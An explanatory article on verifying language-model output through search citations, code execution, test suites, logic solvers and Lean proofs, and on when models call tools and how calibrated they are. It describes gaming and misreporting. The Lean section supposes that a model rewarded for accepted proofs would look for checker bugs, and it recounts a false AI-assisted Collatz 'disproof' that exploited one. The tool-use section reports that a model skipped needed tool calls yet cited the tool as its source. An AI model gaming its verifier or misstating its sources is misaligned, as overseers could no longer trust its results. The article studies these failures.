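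The verdict also does not show whether an answer is complete. In a real example from Min and colleagues, a model's largely accurate biography of Mary I explained how she lost her place in the succession but not how she regained it and became queen. In the extreme case, an answer passes because it says almost nothing. A model asked why a company's revenue had fallen could reply that the company "faced challenges", which its financial report would fully support. Cheng and colleagues disqualify such responses by separately checking whether the answer addresses the request.

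### Citations that do not support the sentence

A citation lets the reader finish the check, but its presence is weak evidence that the sentence is true. In the biographies from 2023, PerplexityAI attached citations to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

In more recent work, Walters and colleagues called a citation unfaithful if the cited page contradicted the answer. With identical search results, this happened in 1.0% of graded answers for Luna, 1.8% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 9.4% for Qwen3-8B. These rates exclude citations that are merely irrelevant, so citations that fail to support their sentence are probably more common.

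When models gave a source, the citation was unfaithful in only 6 of 694 cases where the answer was current, but in 27 of 33 where it was out of date. In most of these outdated cases, the cited page would have shown the reader that the answer was wrong.

Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser and interviewed them about it. In most cases a citation convinced participants without their opening it. One participant asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and trusted a link because it seemed to come from the National Health Service. When the interviewer asked what the site was about, it turned out to offer training, called "Sage and Thyme", in talking to people in distress. The participant began to doubt the answer, though they still thought it sounded logical.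 The study shows that people can accept a citation in place of checking the source, but all the participants came from one university, so it cannot show how common this is.

### Whether the check is independent

A checker is most useful when it does not share the writer's weaknesses. Suppose that 10 of 100 claims are false and that a checker wrongly approves one in ten false claims. One false claim gets through. If the checker relies on the same outdated page as the writer, however, it may approve nearly all ten. Its usefulness depends on how often it fails on the claims that the writer got wrong, which its average accuracy on other texts does not measure.

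Walters and colleagues measured this kind of overlap. They took the prompts that Luna had answered with out-of-date information when using its own search tool, and checked how the seven configurations answered them with results from a different search engine. The answers were out of date in 13% of cases, compared with 5% for prompts that Luna had answered correctly. For unfaithful citations, the figures were 20% and 5%. Some of the overlap arises because Luna was one of the seven. The rest suggests that many models get some of the same facts wrong, so changing the model or the search engine reduces the shared error but doesn't remove it.

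Using a related model to check a response has a further weakness, because models tend to rate their own output more highly. Cheng and colleagues therefore use judge models from two companies to decide whether long responses agree with a document. On their search questions, a single Gemini model grades every system, including other Gemini models, but the risk of bias is smaller because the grader compares each response with a known answer.

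Making checks more efficient can also make them less independent. FIRE saves money by skipping the search when the model is confident. If the same model wrote the text, it may be confident in the mistake it is supposed to catch. Xie, Xing and colleagues reviewed 135 errors and found that 16 came from false information stored in the model. MERMAID's memory has a similar drawback, since one bad stored page can affect the verdicts on many later claims.

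The same problem arises when people check answers by hand. Participants in the Copilot study knew they should check important answers, and many would have used the search engines they believed Copilot had drawn on. That can catch an invented detail or a misread page, but if the top results are wrong, the person will find the same error and take it as confirmation. A more independent check is to consult the original record, such as a company's own announcement of a new CEO, and to search for the question ("Who runs PayPal?") instead of the chatbot's answer.

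## Checking by running code, solvers and proof assistants

Execution tools work by fixed rules and need no sources, whereas a search engine may return the same outdated page that misled the writer. A model or a person first translates the claim into a program, a query or a formal statement. The tool then runs the translation, and the checker compares the result with the answer. Computers rarely make mistakes in running it, so most of the risk is in the translation, which a language model usually writes.

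### One word problem, translated twice

Take an invented problem. A child weighs 44 pounds. The dose of a medicine is 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the syrup contains 20 milligrams per millilitre. How many millilitres should the child take? A chatbot answers "11 ml", and a second model checks this with three lines of Python:

```
weight_kg = 44 * 0.4536
dose_mg = weight_kg * 5
print(round(dose_mg / 20, 1))
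```

The first line converts pounds to kilograms, the second calculates the dose and the third converts it to millilitres. The program prints 5.0, so the chatbot's answer is more than double the right dose.

Now suppose the second model also overlooks the word "pounds" and writes `weight_kg = 44`. The program runs without an error and prints 11.0, which matches the wrong answer. The arithmetic is correct both times. Python can't detect the mistake because the program doesn't include the question, and Python doesn't check that the number assigned to `weight_kg` is in kilograms. The check does harm here because a user who reads "checked with code" has more reason to trust the overdose, and the model may become more confident too.

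### Comparing answers by computation

A calculator or interpreter can determine the result of a computation. Feng, An and colleagues (2025), in *CoSineVerifier*, used this to grade answers in mathematics and science. Their 4-billion-parameter model compares an answer with a reference answer and can call a Python interpreter or a unit converter. In one physics problem, the answer being graded was 8√(5 + 2.5√3)/5 seconds and the reference was √(1604(2 + √3)/505) seconds. These are hard to compare by eye, but Python gives 4.89 and 3.44, so the model rejected the answer.

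The table shows the share of correct verdicts on three benchmarks for answer checkers.

| Checker | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before training | 94.7% | 84.1% | 82.4% |
| OpenAI o3 | 96.1% | 88.7% | 87.5% |
| CoSineVerifier, 32 billion parameters, no tools | 95.7% | 90.0% | 86.4% |
| CoSineVerifier, 4 billion parameters, with tools | 96.6% | 91.9% | 89.7% |

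The small model with tools did better than a model eight times its size that had none, and the margin was widest on SCI-Bench. The two models also had different training, so the tools may not explain the whole difference.

Access to a tool did not guarantee a correct verdict. After a first round of fine-tuning on examples of tool use, 76.9% of the verdicts that involved a tool were correct. Reinforcement learning raised this to 90.0%.

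A worked case in the paper shows how such an error can arise. The answer being checked was −7.00 kJ/mol, and the reference was 5.48 × 10²² eV per mole. The model entered 7.0 into the unit converter, without the minus sign, and got 4.37 × 10²². It rejected the answer because this result didn't match the reference. If the reference had been 4.37 × 10²², the model would have followed the same steps and approved an answer with the wrong sign.

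In another case, the question asked for an RNA sequence that folds into a given shape. The checker tested whether the answer was identical to the reference sequence. Many sequences can fold into the same shape, so this test can reject a correct answer.

The checker is also instructed to accept numbers that agree after rounding to two decimal places, such as 2.909 and 32/11, and answers that lack units. Rounding works for numbers of ordinary size, but it makes 0.001 and 0.004 count as equal because both round to 0.00. A checker that accepts "16" for "16 km" would also accept a "16" that was meant in miles.

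CoSineVerifier needs a reference answer, which it must treat as correct, so it can't check a chatbot's answer to a user's question when no reference exists. It is more useful for grading answers for the training methods that depend on such grades. When Feng and colleagues used it to reward a model for correct answers to mathematics problems, that model did better on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions than models trained with other checkers.

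### Test suites

One run is not enough to check a program that has to work for many inputs. Suppose a hospital asks a model for a function that gives the volume of syrup for any child, with a maximum dose of 200 milligrams. A developer works out the right volumes for children of 22, 44 and 66 pounds, and the function passes all three tests. It could still lack the maximum, which only matters above about 88 pounds, and give a child of 110 pounds 12.5 ml instead of 10 ml.

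A passed test suite establishes that the program gives the expected results in the cases tried. If a program fails on a share f of all inputs, n random inputs will all pass with probability

(1 − f)ⁿ.

| Share of inputs on which the program fails | Chance of passing 100 random tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance of catching the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

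Developers can improve on random tests by choosing inputs where errors are likely, such as the weight at which the maximum takes effect. But if the same model writes both the program and the tests, the tests can be worse than random ones, because the model may omit the maximum from both.

*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) distinguishes code that fails to run from code that runs but does not meet the requirements. Tests are meant to catch the second kind, but in real projects the tests may be incomplete and the requirements vague. Klassert therefore trained probes to predict from a model's internal features whether its code was correct. In the best settings, they reached an AUROC of 0.90 on LiveCodeBench. For programs already known to be wrong, the three lines that the best probe ranked as most suspicious included the fault 81% of the time.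 However, the benchmarks' test suites determined which whole programs were labelled correct, so the probes learned to predict whether code would pass those tests, even where the tests miss faults.

### Answers that must follow written rules

Company chatbots answer questions about refunds, leave or insurance, where the right answer depends on a written policy. A logic checker compares the chatbot's answer with a formal version of that policy. Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery, except for clearance items. Formally, the shop accepts a return exactly when d ≤ 30 and the item is not on clearance, where d is the number of days since delivery.

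A customer writes that a lamp arrived 20 days ago, and the chatbot replies that the shop will take it back. The checker gives a solver the shop's return rule, the customer's facts and the opposite of the chatbot's answer. The solver searches for values that satisfy all three together. If none exist, the answer follows from the rule and the facts. Here a solution exists, because the lamp could be a clearance item, which the rule excludes. The checker can then report the missing fact, and the chatbot can ask the customer for it.

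Unlike a test suite, the solver rules out every exception at once. But it checks only whether the answer agrees with the rules as someone encoded them. If the lamp took three weeks to arrive and the person who encoded the policy counted the 30 days from the order rather than the delivery, the checker will reject a correct answer even though every step of its logic is valid.

### Proof assistants

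Proof assistants can settle statements about infinitely many cases. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes Lean as the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians and uses it mainly for Mathlib, its large library of formally verified mathematics. A user writes a statement and a proof in Lean's language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The lecture notes *Lean* by Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe this as a trusted kernel checking untrusted proofs. The proof can therefore come from an expert or from a model that often hallucinates.

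For the syrup function, a developer could state in Lean that the dose never exceeds 200 milligrams, whatever the child's weight. If the function left out that maximum, no valid proof would exist. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) gives a larger, real example, in which a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a compression library, to Lean and ran its test suite successfully. The AI then proved the code correct for every possible input.

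Such a proof covers only the properties in the formal statement. A function that always returned a dose of zero would also never return more than 200 milligrams. The proof also doesn't cover the other software the program needs. A programmer who searched for bugs in verified Lean software found none in the proven code, but she found one in a part that had no specification and another in the runtime, the software that runs Lean programs.

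#### Gaps and extra assumptions

Lean lets users leave parts of a proof unfinished by writing "sorry" in their place. Users can also add axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns about both, and about commands that leave part of the checking to the compiler. A reader can have Lean list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and work based on Mathlib normally needs only three. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a proof that Claude produced in about eleven days. The proof uses only these three axioms and contains no "sorry".

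Someone still has to run the check, which can take a lot of memory. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, describes an attempt to check the Fermat proof, which had 13 million lines of code. The author's machine ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only after Anthropic provided a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

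#### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel is small but can contain errors. The release note *Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, July 2026) describes a bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug could make Lean accept a proof of any statement, but only if malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel. It did not affect Comparator, the recommended tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

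Six days later, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced a fix for a more serious bug, which could get a false proof past even comparator. skybrian's forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes an account of how the bug was reported and fixed. Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. The "disproof" contained no "sorry" but depended on the bug. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers released a fix within about an hour.

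A separate checker called nanoda did not have this bug, so running both would have exposed the false proof. But Kumar also showed that a single proof could exploit this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. A second checker protects strongly against accidental errors but less so against an author who looks for bugs in both checkers, which a model has an incentive to do if it is rewarded for accepted proofs.

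### The translation gap

None of these tools shows that the formal statement has the same meaning as the original question. This translation gap exists for three lines of Python just as it does for a proof with millions of lines, although it is easier to inspect in the Python.

Xena gives the example of stating Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but someone might write that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but will not accept a proof of it.

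Anyone who tried to prove the statement would soon discover that mistake. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If the translator added the condition that c is smaller than a, the theorem would be trivial, since aⁿ alone would be larger than cⁿ. Lean would accept the short proof, and the file could still be titled "Fermat's Last Theorem".

A formal statement can also be deliberately weaker than the original. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists a proof about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to its description, the theorem is weaker than the version in a Lean benchmark, which requires at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof would miss this difference.

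A statement is harder to inspect when it needs more definitions. Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups with AI, and the essential definitions are contained in about 5,600 lines. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof works, presumably because an error in a definition would usually make such a precise theorem false.

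#### A measurement from medical research

Translation is harder when the question is in everyday language. *VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026) tested this with hypotheses about medical images, such as whether one type of brain tumour is larger than another. The system chooses the patients, measurements and statistical test, writes and runs the code, and gives a verdict. Of 59 testable hypotheses, it judged 81.4% correctly with leading commercial models and 71.2% with smaller open ones. The errors include faulty image measurements and misread results, so the rate of mistranslation is probably lower than the overall error rate.

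VERITAS also shows how a correct calculation can lead to a wrong conclusion when a condition is missing. Suppose a study of 13 patients finds no significant difference between two groups. A program that checks only for significance would call the hypothesis refuted, even though a study that small might have only a 38% chance of detecting a real difference. Stoffl and colleagues therefore use a fixed rule that labels a non-significant result "refuted" only if that chance is at least 80%, and "underpowered" otherwise.

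### OpenAI's mathematics release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that many of the proofs came with Lean versions and that more would follow. According to Xena, about 45% of the manuscripts have some Lean code.

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. According to Xena, none of the three had Lean code. Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step in any attempt at a complete formal proof.

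The withdrawals are still weak evidence that the manuscripts with code are more reliable. All three resulted from the same error, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so a random error would more likely than not have occurred in that group. The reason to trust the formal proofs is how Lean works, and it applies only to what each file states.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, reviewed the release four days after publication. They counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For some results this is easy. One manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs the spacing of prime numbers, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes only nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function.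 A mathematician who knows Lean can compare those nine lines with the claim and rely on the kernel to check the proof.

A month later, Xena found that the code for about 38 of 290 theorems neither stated nor proved the paper's main theorem. For example, one manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who assumed it did would have been wrong about roughly one in eight of these papers. For many of the others, nobody had yet done all the checks that Xena recommends, although the post's author had no reason to expect them to fail.

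The same distinction matters for OpenAI's six papers of December 2026 on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has its smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also state that there are infinitely many counterexamples, which does not follow from the existence of one.

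## When a model should call a tool and how far to believe the result

Checking every statement with a search engine or an interpreter would be slow and expensive, and a tool can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. A system with tools has to decide when to call one and how far to trust its result. Both decisions depend on the model's confidence, which the tools can distort.

### When a call is worth its cost

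Let p be the chance that the model is right without the tool, and r the chance that it is right with it. Let c be the cost of the call in money and time, as a fraction of what a right answer is worth. The model should call the tool when

r − p > c.

The table applies the rule to four questions, with invented probabilities and a cost of 0.05.

| Question | Right without search | Right with search | Gain | Search? |
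|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | 98% | 99% | 0.01 | no |
| Who is the CEO of PayPal? | 50% | 95% | 0.45 | yes |
| When is a stranger's unlisted birthday? | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0 | no |
| Who first said a line that many websites misattribute? | 80% | 65% | −0.15 | no |

The gain can't exceed 1 − p, so at this cost a model with a 95% chance of being right has no reason to search. Low confidence justifies a search only if the tool can help, and a search can't find a birthday that isn't listed anywhere.

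If the tool made every answer right with the same probability r, the rule would simplify to calling it when p is below r − c. With r = 0.9 and c = 0.05, the threshold is 85%. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right but reports 95%. It skips a search that would have raised its chance of being right by 0.30, so after subtracting c it loses 0.25 on average. The opposite mistake loses less here. A model that is right 95% of the time but reports 60% searches when it shouldn't and loses 0.10, half from c and half from lower accuracy.

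Penalties for errors make a tool call more valuable. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, a model with a 70% chance of being right should abstain and score 0. If a search raises that chance to 90%, answering has an expected score of 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6. The search is therefore worth 0.6 points, compared with 0.2 if wrong answers had no penalty.

### Too many calls and too few

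Early studies found that models call tools too often. *SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) defines overuse as calling a tool for a question the model can answer correctly without one. If a model can solve 80% of the questions unaided and calls a tool on 60% of those, its overuse rate is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48% of all questions. Llama-3.1-8B had a rate above 50% on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Two agent systems built on GPT models took about ten times as long as GPT alone on problems that needed no tools. *The Web Tool Trap* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,500 queries. The share of unnecessary searches ranged from 24.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 52.9% for Llama 3.1 70B.

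Overuse rates of this kind exaggerate the waste because they count every call that the model turned out not to need. If a model has a 70% chance of being right and a call that uses few resources would raise it to 95%, it should make the call every time, yet 70% of those calls would count as overuse. A loss of accuracy is better evidence of harm. GPT-4o mini solved 73.0% of the harder mathematics problems in the SMART tests without tools, but only 54.5% when it could use them.

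Newer models tend to make the opposite mistake. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested models on 750 tasks that required a tool and 250 that did not, in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. On the tasks that required a tool, the tool returned a prepared result that contradicted the value a model was likely to remember. In the table, "clean use" means the model called the tool and used what it returned.

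| Model | Clean use | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Added invented details | Called when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |

Of the 19 models in the main comparison, 17 called a tool on fewer than 2% of the tasks that didn't need one. The exceptions were the two Llama 3.1 models, a family that also had high overuse in the earlier studies. The same 17 models skipped the tool on 12% to 29% of the tasks that required it. The models had instructions on when to call a tool and when to answer directly, so they may make more unnecessary calls without that guidance.

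A skipped tool call can be hard for a reader to notice. The small model glm-4-9b, which Soni left out of the main comparison, never called a tool when it needed one. In several cases, its answers still cited the tool as their source and gave plausible values.

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares models' choices about when to call a tool with the results of calling and not calling. Seven models answered each question without a tool, with a required call, and with the choice left to the model. One task was to describe 500 people, places and other things that users had mentioned in real conversations with ChatGPT. The table gives the factual accuracy of the descriptions from 0 to 1, with the share of questions on which the model searched in brackets. The last column uses the better-scoring of the no-tool and required-call answers to each question.

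| Model | Never search | Always search | Model's choice | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |

GPT-5.5 searched on about a third of the questions and gained nothing on average. Mistral never searched, although searching would have helped it considerably. The last column overstates how much better decisions about searching could help, because picking the better of two answers raises the score even when they differ only by chance. This matters most for GPT-5.5, which ran at a setting that makes its answers vary between runs.

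Searching also made some descriptions less accurate. Of the 150 descriptions that GPT-OSS-120B got almost entirely right without search, 48 fell into a lower band of accuracy with it, while 154 of the other 350 moved up a band. Even a free and exact tool can worsen results. Llama 3.2 3B called a calculator on 97% of a set of word problems with large numbers and solved 2% of them. When Wu and colleagues allowed calls on only 20% of the problems, it solved 14%.

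Wu and colleagues also asked the models whether they needed help, without mentioning any tool. GPT-OSS-120B mostly called the tool when it had answered yes. GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after answering no, and Llama 3.2 3B searched on every question regardless of its answer. Getting better at judging their need for help would therefore not be enough for some models, because their tool calls do not follow from that judgment.

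### Believing the tool or the model

ToolFailBench treats whatever the tool returns as correct, so a model that called the tool every time and believed every result would get full marks on the tasks that require a tool. The same model would get the worst possible score on a test by Guo and colleagues, which measured how often models adopted false information that a search returned. The rate ranged from 28.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 67.7% for Llama 3.1 70B.

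A model should weigh the tool's reliability against its own. If a stock exchange's data service returns a different share price from the one the model remembers from last year, it should use the new price. If an anonymous web page contradicts a historical date the model is confident of, it should look for a second source. Neither test gives the same model both kinds of case, so a good score on either may reflect a general habit of trusting or distrusting tools.

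Soni found that models ignored the tool's result most often in finance, with a median of 12.2% across 17 models, compared with 0.7% in cybersecurity. This may be because models have learned plausible prices and company values that conflict with the tool's figure. But the invented results may also be easier to override in some fields than in others, so the comparison does not prove that finance is harder.

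### Training and controlling the decision

Qian and colleagues fine-tuned models to decide at each step of a problem whether to call a tool. For the training data, GPT-4o split more than 3,000 questions into steps, labelled each step as answerable from knowledge or in need of a tool, and gave a reason. On GSM8K, which was not part of the training data, Llama-3.1-8B then made 0.8 tool calls per problem instead of 2.5, with almost the same accuracy (83.4% compared with 83.2%). On questions about new and obscure facts, Mistral-7B went from 6.5 calls to 1.0, and its accuracy rose from 10% to 26%. But a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model solved fewer of the harder mathematics problems after the training (70%) than before (76%).

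All the models learned from the same labels, although a step that is easy for a model with 70 billion parameters may be too hard for one with 7 billion. The training can therefore teach a model which kinds of step usually need a tool, such as looking up a current fact or doing a long calculation, but not the limits of its own knowledge.

Guo and colleagues compared a model's answers with and without tools. Training discouraged the call if the answers were the same and encouraged it if they differed. This lowered the rate of unnecessary searches for Qwen2.5-72B from 47.3% to about 40%. However, the rule also encourages a call that changes a right answer into a wrong one. Comparing both answers with a correct one would avoid this, but it requires questions whose answers are already known.

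Wu and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained a small probe to predict from its internal features whether it needed help. The system then gave searches to the questions with the highest predicted need. With searches limited to 40% of the questions, this raised Gemma 3's score on the description task from 0.67 to 0.71 and an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model's score from 0.74 to 0.78. In the comparison condition, the system allowed the model's own calls in the order they came until it reached the limit. Part of the gain may therefore come from ranking the questions at all, and ranking them by the model's stated confidence might have achieved some of it.

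A second kind of probe, which predicted whether the tool would improve the answer, worked less well. The model's features contain information about what it knows, but not about what a search engine will return. In the decision rule, developers can therefore estimate p much better than r. For example, on the word problems with large numbers, the first probe raised Mistral's use of the calculator from 5% to 43% of the problems. Mistral's score fell from 0.51 to 0.43, and it seems to have needed help that the calculator could not give.

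### The tool-use tax

Tools can lower accuracy partly because the model has to write calls in a fixed format, wait for results and fit them into its reasoning. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, call this loss of accuracy the tool-use tax. They added related but irrelevant text to GSM8K problems and introduced the parts of a tool system one at a time. The table shows the share of problems solved at each stage, averaged over the original and altered versions.

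| Set-up | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words, no tools | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Tool-call format, no tools | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| Calculator that returns nothing useful | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |
| Calculator that returns the problem's correct answer | 89.2% | 93.4% | 82.2% |

For GPT-4.1 mini, the format lowered accuracy by 4.0 percentage points, and the procedure of making calls lowered it by another 37.9. The working calculator restored 27.8, for a net loss of 14.1 points. The 37.9-point figure is probably too high, because a calculator that returns nothing useful can confuse a model in ways that a working one would not. The net loss does not depend on that figure. Even when the calculator returned the correct answer to the whole problem, GPT-4.1 mini still got nearly 18% of the problems wrong.

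Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that distracting text in the input does not cause the tax, although they present it as a weakness that appears with such text. On the original problems, GPT-4.1 mini solved 93.2% without tools and 75.4% with the calculator. That loss of 17.8 points is larger than its average loss across the original and altered problems combined. Both Qwen models also lost more on the original problems than on average.

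The tax was much smaller on HotpotQA questions, where the models searched the supplied text, and the net loss was 0.6 to 2.5 points. GSM8K is also an unfavourable test for a calculator, since these models can do most of the arithmetic unaided. The tax lowers r in the decision rule, so it matters most when the tool adds little.

### How tools change confidence

After a tool returns a result, the model still has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools make models overconfident by comparing three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct: one without tools, one with instructions for using a tool, and one trained to use the tool through reinforcement learning. The tool was search for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics.

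The measure was the model's average confidence in its wrong answers, calculated only on questions that all three versions got wrong. The average therefore can't have changed merely because the tool helped with the easier questions. In the table, the arrows run from no tool, to a tool with instructions, to a tool with training.

| Questions | Tool | Accuracy | Confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
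| Natural Questions | search | 15.5% → 34.3% → 43.1% | 0.879 → 0.901 → 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | search | 18.7% → 22.4% → 27.4% | 0.859 → 0.911 → 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | code | 12.2% → 4.4% → 18.2% | 0.968 → 0.915 → 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | code | 15.7% → 5.8% → 19.8% | 0.968 → 0.904 → 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | code | 63.4% → 48.6% → 77.0% | 0.971 → 0.913 → 0.890 |

Trained tool use raised accuracy on every set of questions, but confidence in wrong answers rose with search and fell with code. Xuan and colleagues attribute this difference to the feedback from each tool. A faulty program often stops with an error message, a sign that something is wrong. A search nearly always returns something, even if irrelevant or false. The model may then treat having searched, or a passage that shares words with the question, as support for its answer.

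The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it directly. The two tools were used on different kinds of questions, and each trained version used a different training method, so the contrast could come from the subject or the training instead of the tool. A better test would give a model the same questions with each tool, or hide the error messages to see whether its confidence rises.

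Training clearly accounts for some of the overconfidence with search. On Natural Questions, about a third of the rise in overconfidence appeared when the model received the search tool, and the other two thirds after training. This fits the finding in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) that GRPO often makes models overconfident. But the code version was also trained with reinforcement learning and became less confident in its mistakes, so training can't be the whole explanation.

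A model can also become less confident in its wrong answers without being well calibrated, because it may have become less confident in everything. On the two AIME competitions, the trained code version's confidence had AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.50, so it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. That version was also 87% to 89% confident in its wrong answers, which is far too high for a reader to rely on. The trained search version did somewhat better on Natural Questions, with an AUROC of 0.60.

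Other work also suggests that feedback from running code may not be enough. *Closing the Reflection Gap* reports that agents often misjudge their own output even after seeing execution results and error messages, including on questions they answered correctly. A program can also run without an error and be wrong, like the one that treated a child's weight in pounds as kilograms. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), three ways of prompting agents for their confidence all gave estimates above the actual success rate. The estimates were still useful for ranking, but needed correction before being read as probabilities.

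### A reward with a margin

Xuan and colleagues tried to correct the overconfidence with reinforcement learning. Their starting point was RLCR (correctness minus the Brier score), which pays 0 at zero confidence whether the answer is right or wrong. Their own reward, the margin-separated calibration reward, keeps the two apart. At a stated confidence q, it pays

- 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) for a right answer,
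- −β₂q² for a wrong one.

Whatever the confidence, a right answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, and this gap of 1 is the margin. With both weights equal to 1, a right answer at 70% confidence earns 1.91 and a wrong one earns −0.49.

The reward encourages honest confidence only if the two weights are equal. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at

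q = β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1 − p)),

which equals p for every p only when β₁ = β₂. Suppose p is 70%. If β₂ is twice β₁, the best figure to report is 54%, and if β₁ is twice β₂, it is 82%. With equal weights β, the expected reward is p + βp² − β(q − p)². It is highest at q = p, and for an honest model it rises with p.

With equal weights, the new reward is less new than it looks. Writing y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, it becomes

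(1 + β)y − β(q − y)².

Dividing the reward by 1 + β gives correctness minus β/(1 + β) times the Brier score. For β = 1/2, the Brier score's weight is 1/3, which Xuan and colleagues tested separately as a weighted Brier reward. Scaling every reward by the same number should matter little under GRPO, so the margin gives calibration less weight relative to correctness.

Three models were trained to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, using questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The training did not include SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions.

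| Model and reward | Accuracy, Natural Questions | ECE, Natural Questions | Accuracy, SimpleQA Verified | ECE, SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, correctness only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 34.8% | 0.610 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, RLCR | 22.3% | 0.091 | 21.2% | 0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, margin | 45.5% | 0.303 | 36.6% | 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness only | 61.1% | 0.363 | 40.7% | 0.441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 65.2% | 0.221 | 24.4% | 0.050 |
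| Qwen2.5-7B, margin | 69.3% | 0.238 | 40.9% | 0.150 |
| Qwen3-4B, correctness only | 45.7% | 0.452 | 42.2% | 0.287 |
| Qwen3-4B, RLCR | 28.5% | 0.115 | 33.1% | 0.036 |
| Qwen3-4B, margin | 45.5% | 0.272 | 41.8% | 0.106 |

RLCR gave the lowest calibration error but roughly halved the 3B model's accuracy on Natural Questions. The margin reward kept accuracy about as high as the usual reward did, or higher, and still reduced ECE substantially. With the weighted Brier reward, the 3B model reached 44.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.307, almost the same as with the margin reward, as the similarity of the two formulas would suggest.

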